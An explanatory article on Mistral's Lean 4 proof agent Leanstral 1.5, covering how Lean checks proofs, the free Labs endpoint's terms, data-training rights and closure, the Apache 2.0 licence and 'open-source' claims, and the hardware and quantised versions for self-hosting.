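# Mistral's free release of Leanstral 1.5 and its promise of "Proof Abundance for All"

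## Machine-checked proofs and what Mistral announced

Leanstral 1.5 is an AI model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean 4, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. The French company Mistral AI put it on a free experimental service on June 30, 2026, and announced it on July 2 under the headline "Proof Abundance for All". Mistral also published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The free service closed on September 30, but the weights are still available.

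The headline "Proof Abundance for All" alludes to a shortage of machine-checked proofs. For decades, a small number of specialists produced them slowly. What such a proof has to contain explains both the pace and the small number of people doing the work.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Ordinary journal proofs are written in prose and leave readers to fill in steps the author thought too obvious to include, whereas Lean fills in a missing step only if it can derive it.

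A small example from the website of Lean concerns factorials. Two rules define them: 0! is 1, and (n + 1)! is (n + 1) times n!. The theorem and its whole proof, with one step to a line, then read:

```
theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < n ! := by
  intro n
  induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The first line names the theorem and, after the colon, states that for every natural number n, the factorial of n is greater than zero. `:=` ends the statement and `by` begins the proof. On the next line, `intro n` picks an arbitrary n, so that whatever is proved about it holds for every natural number. On the last line, `induction n` splits the proof into two cases. The first is the claim for 0, and the second is the claim for n + 1, assuming it holds for n. `<;>` passes both cases to `grind`, an automatic search procedure, with the definition of the factorial as a hint. The first case is immediate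 because 0! is 1. In the second, (n + 1)! is a product of two positive numbers, so it is positive.

Commands like `induction` and `grind`, which Lean's users call tactics, build a complete proof in Lean's underlying logic. The kernel, the small core of Lean, then accepts or rejects that proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, from a Lean developer's point of view, that every proof has to pass this one trusted component. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model came up with the proof, or on how many attempts failed first. The kernel can itself have bugs, and AI tools found some in 2026. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels for rechecking proofs.

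This strictness catches slips that good mathematicians miss. The slide deck *Lean*, on de Moura's site, describes a case from Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA. While Tao was formalising one of his own papers, Lean rejected a step that required n − 3 > 0, because he had established only that n > 2. The step fails at n = 3, and Tao added a footnote to the published paper.

Most Lean proofs begin by importing Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that Lean's users have already formalised. De Moura puts its size at 2.5 million lines. If a new proof needs mathematics that Mathlib lacks, its author must formalise that first, which can be a large job. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes one attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The statement alone needs more than 10,000 lines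 on top of Mathlib, because the library does not yet have the necessary definitions.

### From theorems to programs

Machine-checked proofs are useful to software developers as well as mathematicians. The textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean* describes formal verification as using logic and computation to establish claims stated in precise mathematical terms. Such a claim might be a theorem, or it might be that a piece of software meets its specification. The textbook does not distinguish sharply between the two, because once someone has described a program mathematically, showing that it is correct is theorem proving.

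A specification states precisely what a program should do. Mistral's post on the first Leanstral gives a very simple example. A program called `plus2` adds 2 to a variable X, and its specification is that if X holds n before the program runs, X holds n + 2 afterwards. In a few lines, Leanstral proved this for every value of n, whereas a tester would try only some of them.

No kernel can check whether a statement says what its author meant. Xena's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which asserts that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it will reject every attempted proof. A statement that is true but isn't what the author meant is harder to catch, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

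### Why there were so few

The best record of how much effort machine-checked proof used to take comes from seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which has unlimited access to the hardware). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code does exactly what its specification requires, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and a few low-level parts are correct. They used Isabelle/HOL, a different proof assistant from Lean, and recorded the time they spent.

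| Part of the seL4 project | Effort |
|---|---|
| Writing the abstract specification | about 4 person-months |
| Building a prototype in the language Haskell | about 2 person-years |
| Writing the C code | about 2 person-months |
| Proving the C code correct | about 20 person-years |

The program has 8,700 lines of C. The proof, including its libraries and frameworks, has 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of code. Printed out, it makes a stack of paper half a metre high, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. Some of the 20 years of work went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The part specific to seL4 took 11 years, five times the effort of designing and writing the kernel. Klein and colleagues thought they could prove a second, similar kernel in six years.

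Keeping a proof up to date took still more work. A new system call that took a day to design and write needed up to a week of work on the proof. One deeper change touched less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year to re-verify. Few software teams could have spared that much labor, though the results were good. Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that testing and student projects had found before it began in earnest.

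The figures for mathematics are rougher. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates that formalising a 166-page research paper by OpenAI by hand would take 132,800 person-hours. That is 800 hours a page, and it assumes that a page of research takes 20 times the effort of a page in an undergraduate textbook. The multiplier is a guess, and an error in it would change the total a lot. OpenAI's own check in Lean took 17 hours. Hours of skilled labour and hours of machine time aren't directly comparable, so the gap of nearly 8,000 to one is not a ratio of costs, but no plausible correction would close it.

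Mistral was not alone in ending the shortage of Lean code. By October 2026 Anthropic had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in more than 13 million lines of Lean, five times the size of Mathlib, and de Moura knew of another project with more than 50 million. But access to this code was still limited. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's proof that ran out of memory and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Because of such limits, "for all" is the ambitious part of Mistral's headline.

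### Two releases in four months

Mistral released the first Leanstral on March 16, 2026. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026), the documentation page for that version, describes it as the company's first open-source code agent for Lean 4. A code agent edits a project's files and runs commands, while a plain chatbot only returns text. Mistral built Leanstral for proof engineering, which means writing, repairing and extending proofs in a real code repository, with all its imports, definitions and version changes.

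The model has 119 billion parameters but uses only about 6.5 billion for each token, or word fragment, that it processes. Mistral rounds this to 6 billion in its posts. The active parameters largely determine how much computing each token takes, so the model can need far less computing than its full size suggests. Version 1.5 is a retrained update of the same size. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, the download page for the weights, places it in the company's Mistral Small 4 family.

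Mistral's pages give two dates for the new version. On June 30 Mistral retired the hosted March model and named 1.5 as its replacement. The new model's documentation page, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, has the same date and lists the identifier `labs-leanstral-1-5` and a price of $0. Mistral announced the model on July 2, which is also the release date in its legal register of models, Mistral AI's *Leanstral*. Opper's *Labs Leanstral 1.5.1*, a reseller's catalogue entry, describes a later point release, but Mistral's register lists only the March model and 1.5.

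### What the announcement promised

Mistral AI's announcement, *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), uses the phrase "proof abundance" once, in its title, and does not define it. Neither the Leanstral team nor Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, appears to have explained the phrase elsewhere, and it has no obvious earlier history. Ingeniøren's *Albert Qiaochu Jiang*, a speaker biography of Mistral's head of formal reasoning, comes closest to explaining it. The biography gives "planet-scale autoformalization" as one of his research aims. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a language such as Lean. Although this aim concerns quantity, it is a researcher's goal rather than a description of the product.

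The meaning of "Proof Abundance for All" therefore has to be inferred from what Mistral claimed for the model. The post opens with "a free Apache-2.0 licensed model", Apache 2.0 being a standard open-source licence. Mistral offers both the weights and "a free API endpoint", an address to which programs can send requests, and ends the installation instructions with "It's that simple." It says the model costs about $4 per problem on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition, compared with an estimated $300 or more for a rival system, Seed-Prover 1.5. Mistral also writes that formal methods "can be both effective and practical for real-world use", and cites five previously unreported bugs that an automated search found across 57 code repositories.

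These claims rest on separate evidence. The $4 figure is for competition problems, which are already stated cleanly in Lean. Mistral gives only a relative price for work in a real repository. Leanstral 1.5 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at a seventh of the cost on FLTEval, a benchmark Mistral drew from a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Mistral gives no price for the bug search.

Before it adopted the slogan, Mistral AI had argued in the March post that human review was now the bottleneck in work done by AI, since someone still had to read and debug whatever the machine produced. It proposed an agent that writes the program and also proves it correct against a strict specification. "Instead of debugging machine-generated logic, humans dictate what they want," Mistral wrote.

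That division of labour is attractive because seL4's specification took four months and its proof took 20 years, so a machine that took over the proof would remove nearly all of the work. But people also learn from doing the proof. During the first stage of proving, Klein and colleagues made some 300 changes to their abstract specification and 200 to a more detailed one, about half of them because of bugs in the algorithms or the design. They found out what they wanted partly by failing to prove what they had first written. They conceded that even the finished proof could not guarantee that the specification described the behaviour a user expects. Someone who leaves the proof to a machine will miss much of what Klein and colleagues learned from their failed attempts, unless the machine reports its failures in a form a person can learn from.

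In July Mistral extended its March argument in two ways, one of which was to emphasize quantity. The March post included price comparisons, but its subject was a new way of working. The July post is much more about output, and its chart shows the number of solved problems rising steadily as Mistral allows the model more tokens per attempt. If that trend holds, users can get more proofs by spending more.

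The bug search worked in the other direction, which fits the slogan about dictating less well. Leanstral had to infer the programmers' intent from their code, write the specifications itself, and then try to prove or refute them. It flagged 47 violations, 11 of which pointed to bugs. That is a respectable yield for an automatic search through other people's software. But telling those 11 apart from the 36 that did not lead to a bug takes review, the task Mistral set out to relieve in its March post.

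"Abundance" can mean three things here, and each can be true without the others. First, the tool may be free to use. A student with an account and no budget sends a theorem to Mistral's servers, and Mistral pays for the computing for as long as it chooses, which in this case was three months. Second, the tool may be free to keep. A copy downloaded under the Apache licence remains usable whatever Mistral later decides, but its owner has to find a machine large enough to run it and pay for the electricity. Third, proofs may be cheap to produce, whoever is paying. The measure of this is the full cost of one finished proof, including the failed attempts.

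A company with its own servers could ignore the closure on September 30. The student had no such hardware and went from free proofs to none that day, even though neither the model nor the computing needed for a proof had changed.

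## Free access through Mistral Labs, June to September 2026

The free service that closed on September 30 was part of Mistral Labs, the company's programme for testing experimental models in public. The programme's page, Mistral AI's *Labs*, describes the models as available "for a limited amount of time". Developers use them for free, and Mistral asks for feedback on its Discord server, its subreddit or elsewhere so that it can improve the models faster. By mid-November 2026 the programme had covered five models: both versions of Leanstral, Devstral Small 2 (a coding model), Mistral Small Creative and Shieldstral 1.0.

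Every Labs model's identifier begins with `labs-`, and particular rules apply to models with that prefix. Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* compares Labs with the two later stages a model can reach.

| | Labs | Public Preview | General Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Feedback on an experiment | Launch of a nearly final model | Production use |
| Price | Free | Same rate as General Availability | Standard rate |
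| Silent updates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice before retirement | 1 month | 1 month | 6 months |

A silent update is a change that Mistral makes to a model without announcing it or changing the model's name. This hardly matters for finished proofs, because a proof that Lean has accepted stays valid whatever happens to the model that wrote it. It matters more to a researcher measuring how often Leanstral solves a set of problems, because a rerun in September might test a different model from the one in July. The downloadable weights don't change, so they are better for such measurements.

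Mistral also advises against using Labs models in production. For example, a software company would be ignoring that advice if its build system called Leanstral to repair proofs whenever a programmer changed the code.

### Signing up

The steps for a new user were on the download page for the weights, where Mistral AI gave instructions for the hosted model as well:

1. Open a Mistral account. The free plan was enough.
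2. Turn on "Enable Labs models" on the account's privacy page.
3. Create an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the account.
4. Install Mistral Vibe, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, and give it the key.
5. Type `/leanstall` inside Vibe to add Leanstral, then exit.
6. Go to the folder of a Lean project and start Vibe again with `vibe --agent lean`.

From then on, the user could ask in ordinary English for a proof of a theorem or a repair to a broken file. Vibe ran on the user's computer, while the model ran on Mistral's servers. A user who trusted the agent could add `--yolo` to the last command to let Vibe make changes without asking for approval. Mistral encouraged people to let Leanstral work for hours on long tasks. It also recommended lean-lsp-mcp, a standard add-on that lets AI agents interact with Lean.

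All of this was free, but users needed a Lean project to work on and some comfort with a terminal. The free plan also required a phone number. In spring 2026, when the plan was called Experiment, Mistral AI's help page instructions for people whose number already belonged to another account were to use a different number, cancel the other subscription or pay.

The July 2 announcement did not mention Labs, and its shorter instructions left out the Labs switch. Mistral AI also called the endpoint `leanstral-1-5` in the announcement but `labs-leanstral-1-5` in the documentation. People working in Vibe could ignore the difference, since `/leanstall` set up the model for them. A developer writing a separate program had to pick one, and the longer name was safer because Mistral used it in the documentation and later in the retirement notice. The shorter name was also misleading, because Mistral's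 naming rules give every Labs model the `labs-` prefix, and a name without it looks like that of a preview or production model.

### How much use was free

Mistral published no usage limits for Leanstral. A Mistral help page says its models in general have caps on requests per second, tokens per minute and tokens per month. The caps vary by model and are lowest for free accounts, and customers can see theirs only after logging in. A program that exceeds a cap receives error 429, the standard web code for too many requests.

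The only public figures for Mistral's free usage limits come from a third-party guide hosted on Mintlify, a documentation platform. In spring 2026 it listed the limits for each model as one request per second, 500,000 tokens per minute and 1 billion tokens per month. The guide covered the free tier in general and predates Leanstral 1.5, so that model may have had different limits.

A billion tokens is less than it sounds for an agent, because the caps count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and an agent typically resends its working context with each request. Mistral recommends keeping that context under 200,000 tokens. Near that size, the guide's limits would allow two requests a minute and about 5,000 a month. That would probably be generous for one mathematician but might not be for a research group, because all the members of an organisation share its limits.

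Paying customers can get higher caps, which rise as their total bills pass $20, $100 and $500. Leanstral was free, so using it added nothing to that total, and a group that used no other Mistral model could not have qualified for the higher caps.

### Who could use it

Mistral's commercial terms were more restrictive than its promise of "Proof Abundance for All" suggested. As of May 11, 2026, Labs models were "exclusively available to Mistral AI's commercial Customers" and "restricted to professional use only". ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces the clause on its page *Labs Models Training Opt-Out Carve-Out*.

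Mistral has a separate contract for private individuals in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026), in force from April 7, also bars them from using experimental models with the "labs" prefix. A retired engineer in Lyon, for example, therefore had no right to use the free endpoint to formalise a theorem for pleasure.

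The rules for hobbyists elsewhere were less clear. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025) let individuals use the company's APIs for personal needs and did not ban Labs models, but the commercial terms reserved those models for commercial customers. On August 5, five weeks into the free period, Mistral stopped allowing personal API use. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Terms of Service* (2026), a machine-written summary of the change, reports that only business customers could use the APIs from then on.

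These restrictions may have kept few people out. Mistral told users in its sign-up steps that the free plan was enough, and did not mention a business or a profession. A doctoral student could reasonably have regarded thesis research as professional work. Mistral is not publicly known to have closed anyone's account for proving theorems as a hobby. But the endpoint was "for all" only in that nearly anyone could get access. The contract covered a smaller group, and someone who clicked through the steps was unlikely to learn this.

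### What users gave in return

In return for running the model for free, Mistral received data as well as comments from users. Under its lifecycle policy, Labs models "don't support data collection opt-out".

The more detailed commercial terms from May let Mistral train its models on a customer's inputs to Labs models and the outputs they return, unless the customer has activated zero data retention, a setting meant to stop Mistral from storing that data. Opting out of training for another Mistral product has no effect on Labs models. Mistral advises customers who object to training not to use Labs models.

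The policy rules out an opt-out, but the contract provides something close to one. Mistral may treat collecting data and training on it separately, or it may offer zero retention only to some customers. Neither the Labs page nor the sign-up instructions mention the zero-retention setting. ConductAtlas, not Mistral, advises customers to look for it in Mistral AI Studio, the company's developer platform.

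Two other Mistral AI pages are more reassuring. In the documentation page *Privacy*, Mistral promises not to train on data sent through its API and makes no exception for Labs. In the help article *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*, it warns users of the free mode that it may train on their data but gives them the right to opt out at any time. The opt-out switch is in the admin console, according to Mistral's *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used*.

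A Leanstral user who read only one of these pages could therefore have concluded that Mistral never trained on API data, or that a single switch would prevent it. The contract has specific terms for Labs models, and these override the ordinary switch. It was prudent to assume that Mistral could train on everything sent to Leanstral.

Mistral could also keep training on such data indefinitely, even after the customer closed the account. ConductAtlas' *Training Data License and Opt-Out Carve-Outs* reproduces another clause from the May terms, in which the customer grants Mistral a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide" licence to do so.

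Mistral revised the commercial terms twice while the endpoint was open. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* (2026) summarises the August 5 version, which extended the Labs rules to "Preview Models" and widened the definition of customer data to include the "coding environment". This summary, also machine-written, omits the exception for zero retention. The exception appears again in ConductAtlas' summary of the September 25 version, so it probably remained in force throughout.

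A mathematician who sends Mistral a Lean file for an unpublished theorem discloses the exact statement and definitions, perhaps months before a paper appears. The conversation with the agent also shows which lemmas the mathematician has tried and where the argument is stuck. Mistral is unlikely to publish any of this, but a model trained on it could later suggest the key definition to a competitor. The chance of that from one file is probably small, but the mathematician can't measure it or withdraw the file afterwards. A co-author might also want a say before the file is sent.

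Uploading private code raises a more immediate problem, because a programmer who has promised to keep an employer's code confidential may break that promise even if no model ever reproduces a line. An agent adds to the risk because it searches a project for relevant files and may send some that the programmer never thought about. The September 25 terms also limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid Mistral in the previous 12 months. That limit was zero for a customer that had used only free models, though courts in some countries may not enforce such a cap.

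People working on public projects risked much less. Someone preparing a contribution to Mathlib intends to publish the code anyway, so training on it a few weeks early does little harm.

That kind of data could be valuable to Mistral. In one stage of Leanstral's training, the model receives a theorem statement and tries to prove or disprove it, and Lean's compiler checks each attempt. Real users' theorems would make good new training problems because no human has to grade the proofs. Mistral has not disclosed whether it used them this way.

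### How the endpoint closed

Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that Mistral deprecated Leanstral 1.5 on September 29, giving notice that it would retire the model on September 30. The model's documentation page gives the same deprecation date. Neither page names a replacement, although the changelog names one for each of the two other models Mistral deprecated that day. Under the lifecycle policy, requests to a retired model fail with a 404 ("not found") error.

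One day's notice is far less than the month Mistral promises for Labs models. But the changelog's launch entry, dated June 30, also includes the sentence "This model will be retired on September 30, 2026." If Mistral wrote that sentence at launch, users had three months' notice, more than the company promised.

The sentence was there by mid-November, but there is no public evidence that it was there in June. Its future tense suggests that Mistral wrote it before the endpoint closed. Mistral may have added it after launch, though, because the other launch pages gave no end date. The documentation page had none on June 30, the download page had none on July 3, and the announcement still had none on July 27.

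On September 29, Mistral also deprecated OCR 4.0, a model that reads text from images, with the same retirement date as Leanstral, although OCR 4.0's successor had been available since July. This makes the one-day gap look less like a sudden decision about Leanstral. The company may have been slow to record retirements it had already planned, which would explain the timing of Leanstral's entry but wouldn't show that anyone had told its users earlier.

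Mistral may therefore have given three months' notice, but this is unproven. Even if it did, users had to read the changelog to learn the date. Someone who had followed only the announcement and the installation steps knew at most that Labs models were temporary.

With three months' warning that free access would end, a mathematician halfway through a long formalisation would have had time to finish it or to arrange a machine that could run the weights. A day's warning would have been too short for either. The finished lemmas were safe regardless, because they were ordinary Lean files on the mathematician's own computer.

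### After September 30

Mistral has not opened another Leanstral endpoint. Its changelog lists none up to October 22, and its list of Labs models had no newer version in mid-November.

The one apparent exception is the point release 1.5.1 in the catalogue of the reseller Opper. The entry lists no changes from 1.5 and gives customers no way to use the model there. Opper's page for version 1.5 also has "1.5.1" in its heading. Mistral can update Labs models without notice, so it could have released 1.5.1 without announcing it, but a naming quirk in Opper's catalogue is at least as likely.

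The free plan has also become less useful to developers. On August 11, Mistral AI's *Usage and limits* still described a free mode in which users could create API keys and draw on a monthly allowance. By December 3, according to Mistral AI's *Usage and rate limits*, the allowance no longer covered the API. Free users can still create a key, but requests made with it fail with error 402 ("payment required") until the user buys credits in advance or moves to a Pro, Education or Team plan. If Mistral brought Leanstral back, the sign-up steps from July would no longer be enough unless the company made an exception for Labs models.

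Mistral handled its Devstral coding models differently. It released Devstral 2 and Devstral Small 2 on December 9, 2025, and only the small one had the Labs prefix. On January 27, 2026, the company moved "Devstral 2.0" to paid access, so developers could keep using Devstral 2 if they paid. The changelog entry does not specify whether this change included the small model. Mistral Small Creative joined Labs a week after Devstral. Neither it nor Leanstral has a later changelog entry as a production model.

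### A trade or a trial

The free access was arguably a fair trade. Mistral supplied the computing, which it valued at about $4 per competition problem, and users supplied comments and data. Mistral's Labs page described the models as experimental and temporary. Anyone who spent those three months formalising public mathematics got a good deal, and could keep both the proofs and a copy of the weights.

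A trade is fair only if both sides know the terms, but Mistral's announcement left out the training rights, the restriction to professional users and the closing date. Users could find the first two in the contract if they read it closely. The omissions mattered most to people with confidential work, who were giving up the most for the same free service.

The less flattering view is that the free endpoint was a time-limited trial that Mistral advertised as a lasting gift. The dates fit this view, since the March model ran for three and a half months and its successor for three. But companies usually run trials to win paying customers, and Mistral had nothing to sell them when this one ended. A modest price per token would have kept hosted proofs affordable for professional users with a small budget and no suitable hardware. Mistral has not explained why it didn't set one.

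## The Apache 2.0 licence and running the model yourself

Since the free endpoint closed, the dependable way to use Leanstral 1.5 has been to download the weights and run them on a machine the user owns or rents. Mistral distributes the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which thousands of software projects use.

### What the licence allows

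The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) lets anyone who receives a work copy, change and share it for any purpose without paying. A company may sell a product that includes Leanstral, or charge others to use the model on its servers. It may keep its changes private or release them under different terms.

The licence also covers patents. If Mistral held a patent on a technique in Leanstral, users would be allowed to use that technique as part of the model. Users who sue anyone, claiming that Leanstral infringes their own patents, lose this permission but can still copy and change the model.

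The main obligations apply to people who pass the model on. They must include the text of the licence, mark the files they have changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. If the original comes with a file called NOTICE, they must reproduce its credits too. A mathematician who runs Leanstral on a university server and publishes only the resulting proofs has none of these duties. The licence grants no right to use Mistral's trademarks, except to say where the model came from, and provides no warranty.

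The licence is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so people could keep using their copies after the closure in September. In November, Mistral AI still described Leanstral 1.5 in its documentation as "being phased out", which can only be true of the hosted service.

Mistral could still take down the download page, because the licence does not oblige it to keep distributing the model. But anyone with a copy could put the model back online, and new users would have the same rights as earlier ones. Several people have already published converted copies. Anyone who plans to rely on Leanstral for years should still keep their own copy.

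Below the licence notice on the download page, Mistral AI adds that users must not use the model in a way that "infringes, misappropriates, or otherwise violates any third party's rights". Apache 2.0 has no such rule. Mistral AI has an almost identical clause in its terms of service for consumers outside the European Union, so the addition may be company boilerplate.

Mistral's sentence forbidding users to infringe other people's rights probably changes very little. Someone who uses Leanstral to copy a competitor's protected code is liable to that competitor whether or not Mistral forbids it. The sentence would matter more if a court treated it as a condition of the licence, because a user who infringed someone else's patent might then also lose the right to run the model. Mistral names Apache 2.0 as the licence without qualification, so the sentence is more likely a reminder than a condition.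 A cautious company might still want Mistral to confirm this in writing.

Mistral has imposed much tighter terms on other models. Mistral AI's Research License permits only non-commercial research, applies the same limit to the model's outputs, and lets the company require a user who breaks the terms to delete every copy. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025) gives no rights to a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The Non-Production License, introduced with the coding model Codestral, forbids supplying the model commercially, even free of charge, according to the clause Willison quotes in *Codestral*.

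Mistral AI explained the last of these by saying that partners had built high-margin products on its models without always contributing to its success. The concern remains. *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) describes a larger model that the company released in April under a modified MIT licence. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code into one* calls this a break from the Apache 2.0 licence used for other models, including Small 4, the family to which Leanstral belongs. If Mistral had chosen the Research License for Leanstral, a software company could not have used the model to verify code it sells.

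### Is it "fully open-sourced"?

Only some parts of the Leanstral 1.5 project are publicly available, although Mistral AI describes the model as "fully open-sourced" in the summary of its announcement.

| Item | Published? | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | The 119 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 |
| FLTEval | Yes | The benchmark Mistral drew from the Fermat's Last Theorem project |
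| Proof checker | Yes | Mistral's version of SafeVerify, which compares a finished proof with the theorem it was meant to prove |
| Technical report | Apparently not | An account of the training, promised in March |
| Training data | No | The text, theorems and proofs the model learned from |
| Training code | No | The programs that prepared the data and trained the model |

People who never run Leanstral can still use the benchmark and the checker. A rival company can test its own model on FLTEval, and the checker works on Lean proofs from any source. According to the *SafeVerify* documentation, the organisers of PutnamBench have used the tool to verify some entries on their leaderboard.

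The lack of a technical report is harder to excuse. When Mistral AI released the first Leanstral, it said it would publish one about the training, but it doesn't appear to have done so for either version. In the July announcement, Mistral names the stages of training and outlines two of the environments the model practised in, but not in enough detail for a researcher to repeat the work.

The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition of open-source AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and to make this possible the developer must supply three things:

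- the parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer does not have to share data that it legally cannot, but must describe where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. Leanstral does not meet the requirements for either training code or data. The definition applies the same requirements to "Open Source weights", so the weights alone do not qualify either, and the accurate term for them is "open weights".

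Apache 2.0 is an open-source licence, but it does not require the owner to release the source, which it defines as "the preferred form for making modifications". A programmer can release a finished program under Apache 2.0 and keep the source code secret. Everyone may then share the program, but few people could change it much.

One reply is that most users are interested only in the weights. A participant in the forum thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition* makes this point, comparing weights to a compiled program, and the training code and data to its source code. The same person still objects to calling a release of weights alone open source, arguing that nobody would use the term for software with missing source code.

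The practical half of this argument is strong for Leanstral. Someone who wants a theorem proved needs a working model and a copy of Lean, and the training data would not help. The weights are also more useful than the comparison suggests, because training them further is much easier than altering a compiled program. Hugging Face lists version 1.5 itself as a descendant of the March model, though Mistral also had the original data and code, which outsiders don't have.

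The Open Source Initiative worries instead that weights "reveal only a fraction of the information required for full accountability". This can be serious with a chatbot, because users often have to take its answers on trust. Leanstral's users can have Lean check each proof, whatever the model was trained on. The undisclosed training data is a bigger problem for the benchmark results, because without it nobody outside Mistral can find out whether Leanstral had already seen solutions to some of the problems, and therefore how well its scores predict its performance on new ones.

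Mistral has been equally secretive about another model whose weights are under Apache 2.0. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* lists no information on that model's training data. Microsoft, like Mistral, links open weights with open-source software. Its July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the software pioneers of the 1980s, who wanted developers everywhere to be able to study, modify and improve code. Leanstral's users can modify the model and share the result, but they can study only the finished product. Calling the model "fully open-sourced" is therefore an overstatement, though the phrase is fair for FLTEval.

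### How much memory it needs

Anyone may run Leanstral, but the machine has to hold its 119 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they need about 238 GB of memory. Storing them less precisely reduces this to 119 GB at 8 bits each, or about 60 GB at 4 bits.

The middle figure applies to the original model, because Mistral published the weights at 8 bits. In *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B BF16*, the user sahilchachra (2026) converted them to 16 bits and pointed out that this adds no precision. The larger file is mainly useful for software that expects 16-bit numbers.

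Leanstral uses only 6.5 billion of its 119 billion parameters for each token, but the machine running it needs enough memory for all of them. Much of the model consists of 128 smaller networks, called experts, and it uses four of them for each token. It may use a different four for the next token, so the machine has to keep all 128 available.

A long proof needs additional memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token in its context. Leanstral can handle 256,000 tokens, but Mistral recommends a maximum of 200,000. With Mistral's sample settings for people who run their own server, Vibe starts summarising earlier work at 168,000 tokens.

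Mistral's example splits the model across four GPUs, so each holds about 30 GB of weights. Four 80 GB cards would have roughly 200 GB left for long contexts or several users at once. A single Nvidia B200, which has 183 GB according to sahilchachra, could also hold the 8-bit weights, with 64 GB to spare.

Someone used to running servers can manage the installation. The user installs vLLM, a program that serves AI models over a network, and starts it with one command. A short settings file then directs Vibe to the new server instead of Mistral's. This setup also suits people with confidential code or unpublished theorems, because the model's inputs no longer go to Mistral.

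On the download page, Mistral advised people to use its API if the model's performance was "subpar with local serving". It didn't promise that a private server would work as well as its own. People have not been able to fall back on the API since September 30.

People without suitable GPUs can rent them by the hour, at prices that vary with the card, the provider and the length of the contract. At an assumed $3 per GPU per hour, Mistral's four-GPU arrangement costs $12 an hour, or $96 for an eight-hour day. The hourly total would be $8 at $2 per GPU and $20 at $5. The provider charges the same rate when the GPUs are idle, such as while the user reads a proof. Keeping the $12 machine on for a 30-day month would cost $8,640, which might be reasonable for a busy research group but not for a student who proves a few lemmas a week.

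### Smaller versions from the community

Volunteers have made Leanstral cheaper to run by storing its parameters less precisely, a technique called quantisation. The licence lets them publish the quantised versions without asking Mistral for permission.

*Leanstral-1.5-119B-A6B-MLX-4bit*, by mvid, is a version for Macs with Apple's own chips. It averages 4.59 bits per parameter because mvid kept some sensitive parts at higher precision, including the part that chooses the experts. *LEANSTRAL-WHITEDWARF*, by SEBK4C, uses about 3.2 bits so that the model will run on a powerful home PC. Sahilchachra has a 4-bit version for a single GPU.

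| Version | Size of the weights | Suitable hardware | Known drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's original | 119 GB | Four GPUs in Mistral's example | Cost of the hardware |
| mvid, 4-bit | About 68 GB | Mac with a large memory | Long contexts take a lot of memory |
| sahilchachra, 4-bit | At least 60 GB | One large GPU | No published measurement of the loss |
| SEBK4C, about 3.2-bit | 47 GB | PC with two 24 GB GPUs and 91 GB of ordinary memory | Solved fewer problems in a small test |

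A somewhat cheaper Mac may be enough. *Leanstral-2603 MLX 3-bit* is a version of the March model compressed to about 50 GB by mvid, who recommends at least 64 GB of memory and warns of some loss in quality. Mvid has also made a 3-bit version of Leanstral 1.5, which is the same size as the March model before compression. A participant in the Nvidia forum thread *New MoE, perfect fit for DGX Spark?* reported that the uncompressed March release needed two DGX Sparks, which are small desktop computers built for AI.

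SEBK4C tested how compression affected the model's performance on 120 problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics. With four attempts at each problem, the 8-bit original solved 38 and the compressed 47 GB version solved 29, about a quarter fewer. The test is small, and SEBK4C published the result before finishing the repeat runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance. The compressed version was also an early one that its maker still hoped to improve.

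The test involved far less effort per problem than Mistral's own evaluation, in which Leanstral solved all of miniF2F. The test therefore can't show how compression affects a proof that takes millions of tokens. Small errors might build up over such a long task, or Lean's error messages might give the model enough chances to recover.

SEBK4C tried seven harsher compression recipes, and the resulting models still wrote coherent English but failed completely on Lean code. Anyone choosing a compressed version should therefore test it on a real Lean file rather than in casual conversation. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so the damage is easy to notice.

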